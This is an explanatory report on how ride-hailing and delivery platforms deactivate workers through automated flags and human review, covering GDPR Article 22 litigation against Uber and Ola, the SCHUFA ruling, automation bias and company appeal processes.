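# What gig-platform deactivation disputes show about overseeing automated decisions

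## What is a deactivation, and who or what decides it?

Deactivation cuts off a worker's access to the account through which a ride-hailing or delivery platform gives out work. It can last a few days or be permanent. Companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash typically treat their US drivers and couriers as independent contractors, so closing the account takes the place of dismissal. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a study of a tool that helps a drivers' union estimate lost wages, describes deactivation as algorithmic firing. Software is often the first to flag a worker, and sometimes it also closes the account. Workers have challenged these decisions through company appeals, arbitration, regulators and courts, and their disputes now make up one of the largest public records of people contesting automated decisions about themselves.

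Moises Butron, a driver in Chicago, sent Uber an updated driving licence in late 2025. The new card was a REAL ID, a licence that meets US federal identity standards. It omitted the middle initial shown on the old card because the initial is not on Butron's birth certificate. Uber flagged the licence as fraudulent and deactivated the account. According to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026), Uber reinstated Butron after the station's reporters sent it the paperwork. When some drivers asked whether artificial intelligence was behind such mistakes, Uber replied that "detection systems" may raise the first flag but that a human reviewer had made the errors, and that it deactivates no driver without human review. If so, human review took place but did not prevent the errors.

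### From flag to outside challenge

The process starts when software, a customer or a background check flags an account as suspect. The platform may immediately block the account temporarily. Uber explained in *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a presentation for officials in Minnesota, that drivers may lose access to the app while they are under investigation. In fraud cases, it described suspending drivers before telling them of the violation.

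A person is then supposed to review the flag and either restore access or make the deactivation permanent. Some cases are resolved before this review, such as when a driver whose insurance has expired uploads a new certificate and goes back to work.

A deactivated driver can usually appeal to the platform, and in some places the appeal has fixed deadlines. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) gives drivers 30 days to appeal and lets them submit a written account, dashcam video, audio or a police report. Uber normally answers within 14 days. Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy* gives couriers 90 days to object, with the same 14 days for a reply. In Minnesota, Uber named three grounds for overturning a deactivation: new and relevant information from the driver, an error in the company's own process, or evidence that the complaining rider abuses customer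 support. The first ground requires drivers to provide material that proves their innocence, which is difficult because they may not know what the accusation is based on.

The last step is a challenge involving someone outside the platform. A union, a lawyer or a publicly funded centre can demand records and negotiate, and an arbitrator, regulator or court can sometimes overrule the company. Washington State has gone furthest in making this part of the ordinary procedure. According to its labour department's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, companies must give a deactivated driver the reason, the internal policy at issue, the start and end dates, and the contact details of a centre that can represent the driver. But the scheme excludes cases involving an allegation of assault, harassment or wilful fraud, so a driver in Butron's position, with a valid document and an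 accusation of fraud, might be excluded because of the accusation itself.

The definition of deactivation also varies, which affects every statistic on the subject. Washington and Colorado generally count only blocks that last at least three consecutive days, so a driver there can't appeal a two-day block by software. For Maryland, Uber uses "deactivation" to mean permanent loss of access unless it specifies otherwise, and it notes that state law excludes loss of access due to missing documents, failed background checks and failed facial recognition. Drivers can't work in any of these situations, but the statistics include only some of them.

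### What raises a flag

Fraud detection relies most heavily on software. Programs search trip records for detours that lengthen a fare, trips that a driver accepts without meaning to complete, GPS tampering, and several devices online under one account. For couriers, Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* describes a test for "time-on-trip fraud", which looks for a pattern of deliveries that take much longer than GPS estimates and than other deliveries in the same city. A courier who is repeatedly sent to slow restaurants could presumably fit that pattern without cheating. Uber says that fraud specialists take part in the reviews. What counts as fraud can also shift. Uber told Minnesota that drivers do not lose their accounts over a high cancellation rate, yet for couriers it classes an unusually high number of cancellations after acceptance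 as fraud.

Document checks cover both expired licences and suspected forgeries. Spotting an expired licence takes only a comparison of dates, and the worker can fix the problem. Identifying a forgery takes judgement, and according to Uber's account of the Chicago cases, software may flag the document but a person decides. Uber's list of common missteps under "fraudulent documents" includes photocopies, phone screenshots and pictures with part of the page missing, so a careless photograph falls under the same heading as a forged licence. A lawful name change can also lead to a loss of access. ABC7 Chicago reported that Valorie Maloney, a driver from Wisconsin, lost access over an alleged fraud after updating a licence to show a married name.

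Face matching checks whether the person at the wheel is the account holder. Uber's Real-Time ID Check asks for a photograph taken on the spot, which must match the profile picture. Poor light can make an honest driver fail, and so can a changed appearance. Uber's US policy sets out no human step specific to this check, although it lists failing it, with expired documents, among the most common reasons for losing access. (The Colorado version names background checks in its place.)

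Background checks draw on driving records and criminal history, and they repeat for as long as the worker stays on the platform. The rule is mostly a list of disqualifying entries, including pending criminal charges, so a driver can lose access without a conviction. Uber does not say who reads the record or how much discretion that person has. It says that failing the check generally counts as a loss of eligibility, which drivers cannot appeal in the app unless local law requires otherwise.

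Deactivating drivers for low ratings requires hardly any judgement by the company. Riders give one to five stars, and software averages the last 500 scores. In Minneapolis and St Paul, the minimum average in 2023 was 4.5, which Uber called the lowest in the country. Uber warned drivers who were close to the minimum and suspended those who fell below it until they completed a course. Drivers who then failed to raise their average within a limited number of trips were permanently deactivated. Each low score matters more for new drivers because they have fewer ratings. For a driver with 500 ratings, replacing a five-star rating with a one-star rating lowers the average by 0.008, so it takes 50 such changes to fall from 4.9 to 4.5. For a driver with 50 ratings, it takes five. In August 2023, Uber began excluding low scores from abusive riders and scores that came with complaints about price,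 traffic or bad maps.

When a customer complains, the first signal comes from a person. Uber told Minnesota that support agents read every consumer report and that it bans nobody over a safety report without human review. More recently, Uber has let drivers see reports in the app and answer them. Software plays a supporting role, for instance when phone sensor data suggests that a driver accused of speeding drives carefully. For reports of sexual assault, Uber requires neither corroboration nor conclusive proof, a standard it developed with organisations working against gender-based violence. Uber thus accepts some risk of removing an innocent driver to lower the risk of leaving a dangerous one on the road. Often no further evidence exists, so reading the file more carefully will not remove that trade-off.

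### How much human review the companies promise

The companies' general position is that software finds suspicious accounts and people make or check the serious decisions. Uber has said this for years. UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong* (2021) recounts that Uber told the broadcaster ITV in 2021 that a person examines the algorithm's decision before any account closes. But Uber's exact promise varies by place. For Portugal, Uber writes that "there will always be a manual human review". For Kenya, Uber's *Understanding why drivers and couriers can lose access to their accounts* promises one "where possible". For the United States, Uber says that manual reviews "will always play a role", which could describe almost any arrangement. The slides for Minnesota said that humans review the "vast majority" of decisions about account access, which implies that some decisions get no human review.

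Most of these statements can be reconciled if the firm promise covers only permanent deactivation and the remainder are temporary blocks. Uber made roughly this defence when the Dutch data protection authority fined it €825 million in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority disagreed on the second point, finding that computers had sometimes permanently shut out drivers with low ratings. The European Data Protection Board notes in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the violations have stopped and that Uber's appeal is pending.

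### Why the temporary block matters

A driver earns nothing through a blocked account, even if the platform later restores it. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair. Human review that starts after the block can shorten this loss but not prevent it, and reinstatement alone does not make up the lost pay.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe a formula in Washington's rules, first set in Seattle, that compensates a wrongly deactivated driver at the average daily earnings of the preceding twelve weeks, plus 12% interest. If the platform does not supply or accept earnings data, the formula uses $200 a day. At that rate, a driver who appeals on the first day and waits the 14 days that Uber allows itself in Colorado loses $2,800 during the wait.

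A deactivation can also end a driver's work on other platforms if a licensing body acts on the first platform's suspicion. Uber accused Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver, of sharing an account and reported the matter to Transport for London, the city's licensing body. Abdalla denied the accusation, but Transport for London withdrew the licence, which also ended Abdalla's work on the rival apps Kapten and Bolt. Abdalla took a lower-paid delivery job. A magistrates' court later ordered the licence restored, and UNLEASH reported that the chair of the bench criticised Transport for London for accepting Uber's evidence without investigating the dismissal.

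There is a case for blocking first when waiting would put other passengers at risk, such as when a stranger is driving on someone else's account or a passenger has reported an assault. Transport for London had pressed Uber about unauthorised drivers who put their photographs on other people's accounts. The case is much weaker for a suspected detour or a rating of 4.49, where a day's delay would cost the company a few fares at most.

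The systems that impose such blocks are mostly simple. A rating rule computes an average, compares it with a threshold and closes the account. It is much simpler than an AI agent in the current sense, which is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a task over many steps. The rule is still an autonomous decision-maker because its output takes effect on a person without anyone reviewing it first. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that deactivated accounts in this way for years with no human review. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), from the French data protection authority, explains that temporary blocks counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". By this measure, a simple threshold that acts alone has more autonomy than an advanced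 face-matching model whose result goes to an employee who can reject it.

### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

European law makes much the same distinction. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a prohibition. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

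Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, does not let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated in law. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority, carries the same test. In 2021, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to Uber and ordered it to reinstate six drivers, in a case the company had not contested.

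Article 15 lets a driver ask a platform for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the platform makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, the driver can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. The request is normally free. The platform must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex and it extends the deadline. It may withhold material if providing a copy would harm the rights of others, such as a rider who complained.

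The two articles depend on each other slightly awkwardly. To win under Article 22, a driver has to show that no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and the company holds the evidence. The obvious way to get it is a data access request. But the duty to explain the logic applies most clearly to solely automated decisions, so a company that says a person decided can also say it owes no explanation. The driver would then have to show that the decision was automated before getting the evidence needed to show it.

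These rights may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments unveiled in November 2025, would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026 and was still waiting for Parliament's. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in the EU, but Britain has replaced it with its own provisions. The United States has no federal law on deactivating rideshare drivers, only a patchwork of state and city rules. The Chicago ordinance that Nagaraj Rao and colleagues list deals with publishing trip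 data, and Butron went to a television station.

### Four tests and two rates

Whether a person looked at a decision is a poor measure of oversight, since a person apparently looked at Butron's licence. Four tests better reflect what a worker needs: whether the oversight found the error, whether it reversed the decision, whether it did so before the worker lost income that nobody would repay, and whether it changed the rule or practice that produced the error, so that the next driver with the same kind of document is safe.

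In Butron's case, Uber's review failed the first test, and journalists supplied what it had missed. Uber then reversed the deactivation, but only months after the flag. There is little evidence on the fourth test. Uber told ABC7 Chicago that it was improving its fraud detection and would let drivers request additional reviews. More reviews would help people after a wrongful deactivation, but they would not stop a missing initial or a married name from looking like forgery.

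A reinstatement does not by itself prove that a deactivation was wrongful, meaning that its stated ground was false or that the platform's rules or the law did not allow it. Joe Covington, another driver in the same report, had been trying to get back on the platform since 2022, after Uber decided that a vehicle inspection document had altered dates, which Covington denies. Uber reinstated his account in 2026, saying the ban came from "previous policies", but did not concede that it had been wrong about the document.

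Two easily confused rates measure how often deactivations are reversed. The reversal rate is the share of a stated group of cases that ends in reinstatement. The catch rate is the share of all wrongful deactivations, contested or not, that a form of oversight reverses. It equals the share of wrongful deactivations that reach the oversight multiplied by the share of those that the oversight reverses.

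Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongfully. Fifty drivers appeal, 40 of whom are innocent, and the platform reinstates exactly those 40. The reversal rate among appeals is 80%, even though the reviewers have made no mistakes. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrongful closures that are reversed, is only 20%, because 160 innocent drivers never appealed. The reversal rate among all closed accounts is 4%. A company and a union could therefore each cite a correct figure and give very different impressions of the same platform.

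Published reversal rates need the same care. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite a study from Washington State in which platforms overturned 80% of deactivations on appeal. In Minnesota, Uber reported that a Somali community organisation had submitted 51 cases for another review and that about 12% of those drivers, or roughly six, got their accounts back. The two groups selected themselves in different ways under different rules, and appeal files can't be used to count the wrongly deactivated drivers who found other work and never appealed. Estimating that number would require a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never complained, and an independent reviewer with access to the evidence in each case.

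## Did human reviewers inside the companies catch mistaken flags?

The public record doesn't show how many mistaken flags reached company reviewers, or how many of those the reviewers cleared. The closest available evidence comes from a group of lawsuits in Amsterdam in which Uber had to describe what its reviewers did. A district court accepted Uber's description in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court asked for proof and found it insufficient for three of four drivers.

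Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so drivers from other countries sued there. In October 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, filed a complaint for four former drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, Uber had dismissed each of them for "fraudulent activity". The drivers denied it, and nobody had reported the alleged fraud to the police. The union also said Uber had shown the drivers no evidence and allowed no appeal. In one case, the accusation was that Uber's systems had detected irregular trips, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

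### The rulings of March 2021

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided the four drivers' case together with two related ones, in which drivers sought data from Uber and from Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company then operating in Britain. The deactivation case depended on the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

Uber said that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for possible fraud and alerted a specialised group of employees, the Operational Risk team. By Uber's account, which the Dutch law firm De Clercq summarised, the team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, to confirm or rule out fraud. Two team members had to agree to a deactivation.

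Having two reviewers is a decent safeguard on paper, because either can stop a deactivation. If each independently catches half of all mistaken flags, only a quarter get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer knows what the first concluded, and disappears if the fact that would clear the driver is not in the file. Suppose a driver took a long detour because the police had closed a road. Two careful reviewers could read the trip record and both see a padded fare, and only the driver could tell them about the closure.

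The court did not test any of this. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat one party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. The drivers claimed that the decisions were automated, but the court considered that they had not contested Uber's description of the team. It therefore found that the decisions were not solely automated and refused the drivers an explanation of the algorithm's logic. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, objected that the March rulings made drivers prove automation before they could demand transparency.

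Uber's win was partial. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the deactivation ruling, notes that Uber had never told two of the four drivers what fraudulent behaviour it was accusing them of. The court ordered Uber to give those two the personal data behind its decision so they could check it.

In the Ola case, the court did find one solely automated decision with significant effects. When Ola's system classed a ride as invalid, it deducted money from the driver, and no person took part. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no European court had recognised a right to such an explanation before. Somewhat oddly, an Ola driver who lost part of a fare could learn the reasoning, while an Uber driver who lost the whole account could not, because Uber had said a team of people was involved.

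Gellert and colleagues called the Uber case "clear-cut" because a whole team had made the decisions. That was a fair reading of the uncontested facts, but the team's existence is little evidence of how it handled a particular driver's file.

### The reinstatement order that became public in April 2021

A month later, news outlets reported what looked like the opposite result. Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* described an order for Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers because an algorithm had dismissed them. The court annulled the deactivations and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts.

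The district court issued the order on 24 February 2021, before the March rulings (Zwenne, 2022), and ADCU publicised it on 14 April. It was a default judgment, given because Uber did not appear. Dutch courts generally grant the claim in such cases unless it seems unlawful or unfounded, so the court had not examined Uber's review process or heard its defence.

Uber told the trade publication TaxiPoint that it had learned of the case only on 8 April because the drivers' lawyers had failed to serve the judgment on a board member in person, as Dutch procedure required (*Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling*, 2021). It said it would apply to have the judgment set aside and would defend itself as it had in March. The outcome of that application is unclear. The 2023 appeal judgments arose from the March cases, so they neither confirmed nor overturned the reinstatement order.

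Within about two weeks, the same court reached opposite conclusions about whether Uber's fraud deactivations were automated. Each time it relied on one side's account of the facts, which the other side had not contested, so neither ruling is good evidence of what the reviewers did.

### What the appeal court asked for

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three March cases on 4 April 2023. In the deactivation case, ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, Uber gave a fuller account of its process. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes fraud-detection software called ERAF that applied dozens of rules, followed by a review by two members of the risk team in Kraków, Poland. Under their protocols, the reviewers were to look beyond the software's information to other facts and circumstances. Uber's messages to drivers 1, 2 and 4 did not specify what they had done wrong, and Uber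 told all four drivers that the decision was final.

This time the court placed a heavier duty on Uber to substantiate its denial that the decisions were solely automated, because Uber held most of the relevant information. The drivers still had to assert that the decisions were solely automated and, if necessary, prove it (paragraph 3.20, reproduced in Dutch in Zwenne (2024), *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*). This eased the circular problem in which drivers need the company's evidence to establish their right to see it. Three weeks earlier, in a case against Facebook, the district court had gone further and put the burden of proving lawful data processing on the company.

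Uber did not meet that duty for drivers 1, 2 and 4. It had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. It had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge those employees had. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds a gap that is especially relevant here: the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided, on the basis of that conversation, whether to make the block permanent. (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. That contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning, and it contradicts paragraph 3.24 of the judgment, where the court held that Uber had not sufficiently shown actual human intervention.)

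In the judgment's best-known phrase, the court held that Uber had not shown its employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, overstates this as a finding that the reviews "are only a symbolic act", and ADCU uses similar words. Uber's failure to prove its case is compatible with reviewers who approved every flag in seconds, and also with reviewers who worked hard but left no record that Uber was willing to produce. It is reasonable to suspect the first, since Uber had every incentive to produce a good record if it had one. But Uber had also argued that explaining its anti-fraud process would expose trade secrets and help cheats, which may be why it did not produce one.

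Uber rejected the result. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a spokesperson said the court had failed to recognise "the robust processes we have in place, including meaningful human review". The company correctly pointed out that the earlier court had acknowledged the human review, but that court had accepted it because nobody had challenged it. Uber also said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. In October 2023, when the district court penalised Uber for still withholding information about the decisions, the company again argued that they had not been automated, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

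The cases of the four drivers who joined a union's lawsuit can't be used to estimate how often the Kraków team made mistakes, because they aren't a representative sample of everyone it reviewed. Uber's practice has also drawn broader criticism outside the courts. According to the OECD, the Dutch national contact point, which applies the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, concluded a complaint against Uber in May 2025. It found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective ways to complain. That finding covers more than four people, but it concerns the whole process and doesn't measure how well reviewers judged flags.

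The appeal court's reported findings also leave open whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud. The court decided how Uber had made its decisions and what the company had to disclose about them, so Drivers 1, 2 and 4 could have won even if they were guilty. The most telling evidence on whether reviewers caught mistaken flags is therefore that Uber supplied no examples of reviewers clearing drivers after talking to them. If that happened regularly, Uber could have described a few cases without revealing how its software worked.

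### Why driver 3 lost

Uber's message to driver 3 described the behaviour that had led to the deactivation. More importantly, Uber said it had held a personal interview with the driver before deactivating the account, and driver 3 did not dispute this. The court considered this enough to make actual human intervention plausible and rejected driver 3's claim.

The software and the two-person rule were apparently the same for all four drivers, but only driver 3's case involved an interview, an event with a definite time and the driver as a participant. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of human oversight, argues that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. That seems right for a review done entirely at a desk. If Uber says that two people studied a file in Kraków, the driver has no way to know whether they did. But a driver can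 deny that an interview happened, or describe how it went.

The interview also came before the deactivation. A later conversation might correct a mistake, but it would not show that a person had helped make the decision. The interview could also bring in facts that no trip record contains, such as the closed road. A desk review might satisfy a court too, if logs showed what the reviewers had examined and that they sometimes rejected the software's flags. Uber offered no such evidence for the other three drivers.

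The interview may have achieved little for driver 3, since an employee could hold a polite ten-minute conversation with the decision already made. The court was deciding whether a person had intervened, and "sufficiently plausible" is a modest standard. Driver 3's case shows what evidence of a real review can look like, but it doesn't show that the review was good or that the accusation was true.

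The court also limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Drivers 1, 2 and 4 therefore became entitled to aggregate-level information about the factors in the decision and their relative weight, but driver 3 did not. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted such an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers that reading but concedes that the Dutch one is understandable because the GDPR's wording is unclear. Under the Dutch reading, a driver who has had a real interview gets less information about the software than a driver whom nobody contacted. A company could reasonably conclude that a short interview is less burdensome than disclosure,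 although drivers would at least get to speak.

### When the score is already the decision

The other two appeal judgments of 4 April 2023 dealt with what the software produces before anyone reviews it.

Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for its drivers, expressed internally as suspicious or not suspicious. In ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804, paragraph 3.37, the court held that the score itself significantly affected drivers because Ola's further measures depended on it. A bad score also implied a serious accusation, which could lead to a report to the London regulator and the loss of a taxi licence, as happened to Abdifatah Abdalla after Uber accused him. Zwenne notes that the court treated the score as the automated decision, rather than any measure Ola might later take based on it.

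The court treated average ratings similarly in ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796. Uber argued that passengers give the ratings and that it merely combines them. The court answered, at paragraph 3.35, that under Uber's privacy statement the combined rating could be a ground for deactivation. Calculating the average could therefore considerably affect a driver, even if indirectly.

Eight months later, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, ruled on a related question in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated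 decision under Article 22 if a third party relies on it heavily in making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court ruled this way partly because, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The Court also confirmed, at paragraph 52, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

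SCHUFA weakens the defence that a person took the last step. Zwenne stresses the change from "solely" to "mainly", since a lender's employee might be free to ignore the score but almost never do so. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that a company could comply with the EU AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

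Applying the SCHUFA ruling to a ride-hailing platform requires further argument, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and there was a risk that neither would explain the decision. A platform runs both the fraud software and the review team, so it can't claim that someone else holds the information. A court could still ask how heavily the reviewers rely on the flag, as the Ola judgment suggests, but the SCHUFA ruling does not make every internal flag a prohibited decision.

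Reviewers' reliance on automated flags is hard to measure from confirmation rates alone. Suppose the reviewers at two companies each confirm 98 of every 100 fraud flags. At one company, only two flags are mistaken, and the reviewers catch both. At the other, 30 are mistaken, and the reviewers miss 28. From outside, both companies' decisions seem to depend equally on the flags, and only an independent check of the flags would reveal the difference.

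### Pa Edrissa Manjang and the face check

Facial recognition seems like an easier case for human review, since a person can compare two photographs without knowing about GPS data or fraud patterns. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, began delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. In 2021 Uber removed his access, citing repeated mismatches in the selfies he had submitted to prove his identity, though he said the photographs were of him.

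Manjang brought a race discrimination claim in an employment tribunal, with funding from ADCU and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Uber tried and failed to have the claim thrown out early. In March 2024, before the full hearing, the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum. By then Manjang had regained access and was working for Uber Eats again.

In response to the settlement, Uber disputed the usual account of the case, in which an algorithm dismissed a courier. The company said that its identity check includes "robust human review" and that automated facial verification was not the reason Manjang had temporarily lost access. If that is accurate, at least one person looked at the case and did not prevent the removal. That person might have misjudged the faces or trusted the software's finding that they did not match. Matching photographs of strangers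 is hard for people too, particularly when the light or the angle is poor.

A trial could have determined which of these happened. Uber instead paid to end the claim, which companies do for many reasons, including the cost of a long hearing. The tribunal made no finding that the software was less accurate for Black people, that Uber had discriminated, or that its human review was absent or careless. The tribunal had refused to dismiss the claim early, but that meant only that the claim was arguable. The case also set no precedent, so the next courier with the same complaint would have to start from the beginning.

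*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which uses Uber's check as an example of a high-risk system under the AI Act, refers to multiple reported failures, especially for drivers from ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups. It describes a process in which two consecutive failures ended a driver's contract and led to the loss of driver and vehicle licences. That description mentions no human reviewer, which is hard to reconcile with Uber's account. But the paper aims to model the system's risks in a standard format, and it relies on earlier reports for the failures. Such reports show that errors happen, but comparing error rates between groups would require knowing how many honest drivers in each group took the check, how many failed it, and how many of those a reviewer then cleared.

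### Three ways for a review to fail

A company can truthfully say that a human reviewed a file even if nobody studied it, or if somebody studied it and misjudged it. This section separates three failures because they call for different remedies.

In some cases there is no real review, because software closes the account or an employee approves the closure without examining the evidence. Article 22 is aimed mainly at such cases, and drivers 1, 2 and 4 persuaded the appeal court that Uber had not ruled out this lack of review.

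Deference to the flag is less visible. The reviewer reads the file but assumes from the start that the software is probably right, and interprets the evidence accordingly. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. Someone who has just read the words "suspected fraud" sees fraud in a long delivery that they might otherwise have blamed on a slow restaurant. The reviewer may be conscientious and have full authority to reject the flag, so a court that checks only for competence and authority could miss the problem.

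Reviewers can also make mistakes that the software did not cause. The evidence may be ambiguous, the instructions may be poor, or the reviewer may not know that a legitimate licence can omit a middle initial. Uber blamed human reviewers for the Chicago licence errors, but its explanation does not show whether they made the mistakes independently or partly because they deferred to the flag.

A company could run an experiment to separate the reasons its reviewers miss mistaken flags. It would take 100 closed cases in which independent investigators had established that the flag was mistaken, remove the outcomes, and give the files to two comparable groups of reviewers. Both groups would see the underlying evidence, but only one would see the software's flag. If the group without the flag cleared 80 drivers and the group with it cleared 50, the difference of 30 would be the effect of deference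 to the flag. The 20 drivers not cleared by the group without the flag would reflect reviewers' own mistakes or gaps in the files. If the company's ordinary process had cleared only two of the same 100 drivers, the company was probably not reviewing most cases in any useful sense.

Better training might help with the 20, and so might asking for the driver's side before deciding. To reduce the 30, a company could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the flag. None of these changes would help a driver whose file nobody opens. An internal appeal has the same problem if the team that made the first decision gets the same file back, with the flag still attached and a colleague's approval added.

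## Do the companies' own appeals correct wrongful deactivations?

Uber and Lyft reverse some deactivations on appeal, but neither appears to publish how many appeals it receives or grants. Neither company would share recent deactivation figures when Capital & Main's *Striking Back* covered the subject in 2024. The available figures come from city records, surveys by drivers' groups and a guild that receives money from Uber. The reported share of drivers reinstated ranges from under 4% to 90%, mainly because each source counted a different group of drivers.

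### How an appeal works

Uber takes appeals through its Review Center, a part of the driver app that opens only after a deactivation. According to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver’s Seat* (2026), the driver sees the reason for the deactivation and, when available, a record of earlier contact with support. The driver can then request a review and upload supporting material. Uber promises that a real person evaluates every appeal. It also offers to pay for a drug test if a driver wants to dispute a report of impaired driving.

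Uber's appeals process excludes some drivers. Under its general US policy, drivers should be able to request a review of any loss of access that lasts more than seven days and that they can't fix themselves, except in "the most serious cases". New York City drivers can also appeal to a review panel, with hearings facilitated by the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit specialising in out-of-court disputes. The panel rules that Uber (2020) set out excluded appeals over theft or reckless driving on the app and over physical or sexual altercations, the accusations that do a driver the most damage if they are false.

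Lyft's process begins with a report from a user or a signal from the app. The company may block the account while an agent investigates, and then emails the driver its decision, according to *Deactivations* (Kent, 2023), a Lyft presentation for officials in Minnesota. In safety cases, Lyft's team contacts the complainant and any witnesses and examines messages and route data. If the driver appeals, a different member of the safety team reviews the evidence, as Wishnia explains in *NYC App-Based Drivers*. A Lyft spokesperson quoted in POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) says the company phones the driver during the investigation and emails if nobody answers.

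A fresh reviewer is better than asking the same person to reconsider. But Lyft told NBC Chicago in *‘Heartbreaking'* that it may reinstate a driver "if there is new evidence or information" that would change the original decision, and Uber's main reason for overturning a deactivation is much the same. This helps a driver who later finds a dashcam recording, but a driver who sent the right document the first time has nothing new to send if the reviewer misread it. Uber also overturns deactivations because of its own errors, but only if the second reviewer notices them.

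Drivers describe a much less orderly process than the companies do. Deactivated drivers in California told CalMatters (2026) that they first seemed to be talking to bots, then reached agents working from a script, and rarely reached anyone with the power to help. Their organisation, Rideshare Drivers United, sued Uber on 20 April 2026. The suit relies on Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that lets platforms treat drivers as contractors and promises them an appeals process. Rideshare Drivers United argues that Uber never created a real one, and wants the court to make Uber treat its drivers as employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Bypasses California Employee Carve-Out Law, Suit Says* (2026). Uber called the suit a publicity stunt and pointed to the description of its Review Center that it had published three days earlier.

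Proposition 22 does not define an appeals process, which creates a difficulty for both sides. A company might comply by providing a form, having a person read it and sending a reply, even if that person almost never changes a decision. CalMatters found that California has assigned no state agency to enforce the measure, so nobody has had to settle what counts as an appeals process before now.

Gig workers in India have a similar complaint about chat support to the one in California. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people involved in the industry in India. Workers used chat support more than any other channel for grievances, but it worked badly for penalties and deactivations, and they wanted a guaranteed handover to a person within a fixed time. Sixteen workers are too few to measure how common these problems are.

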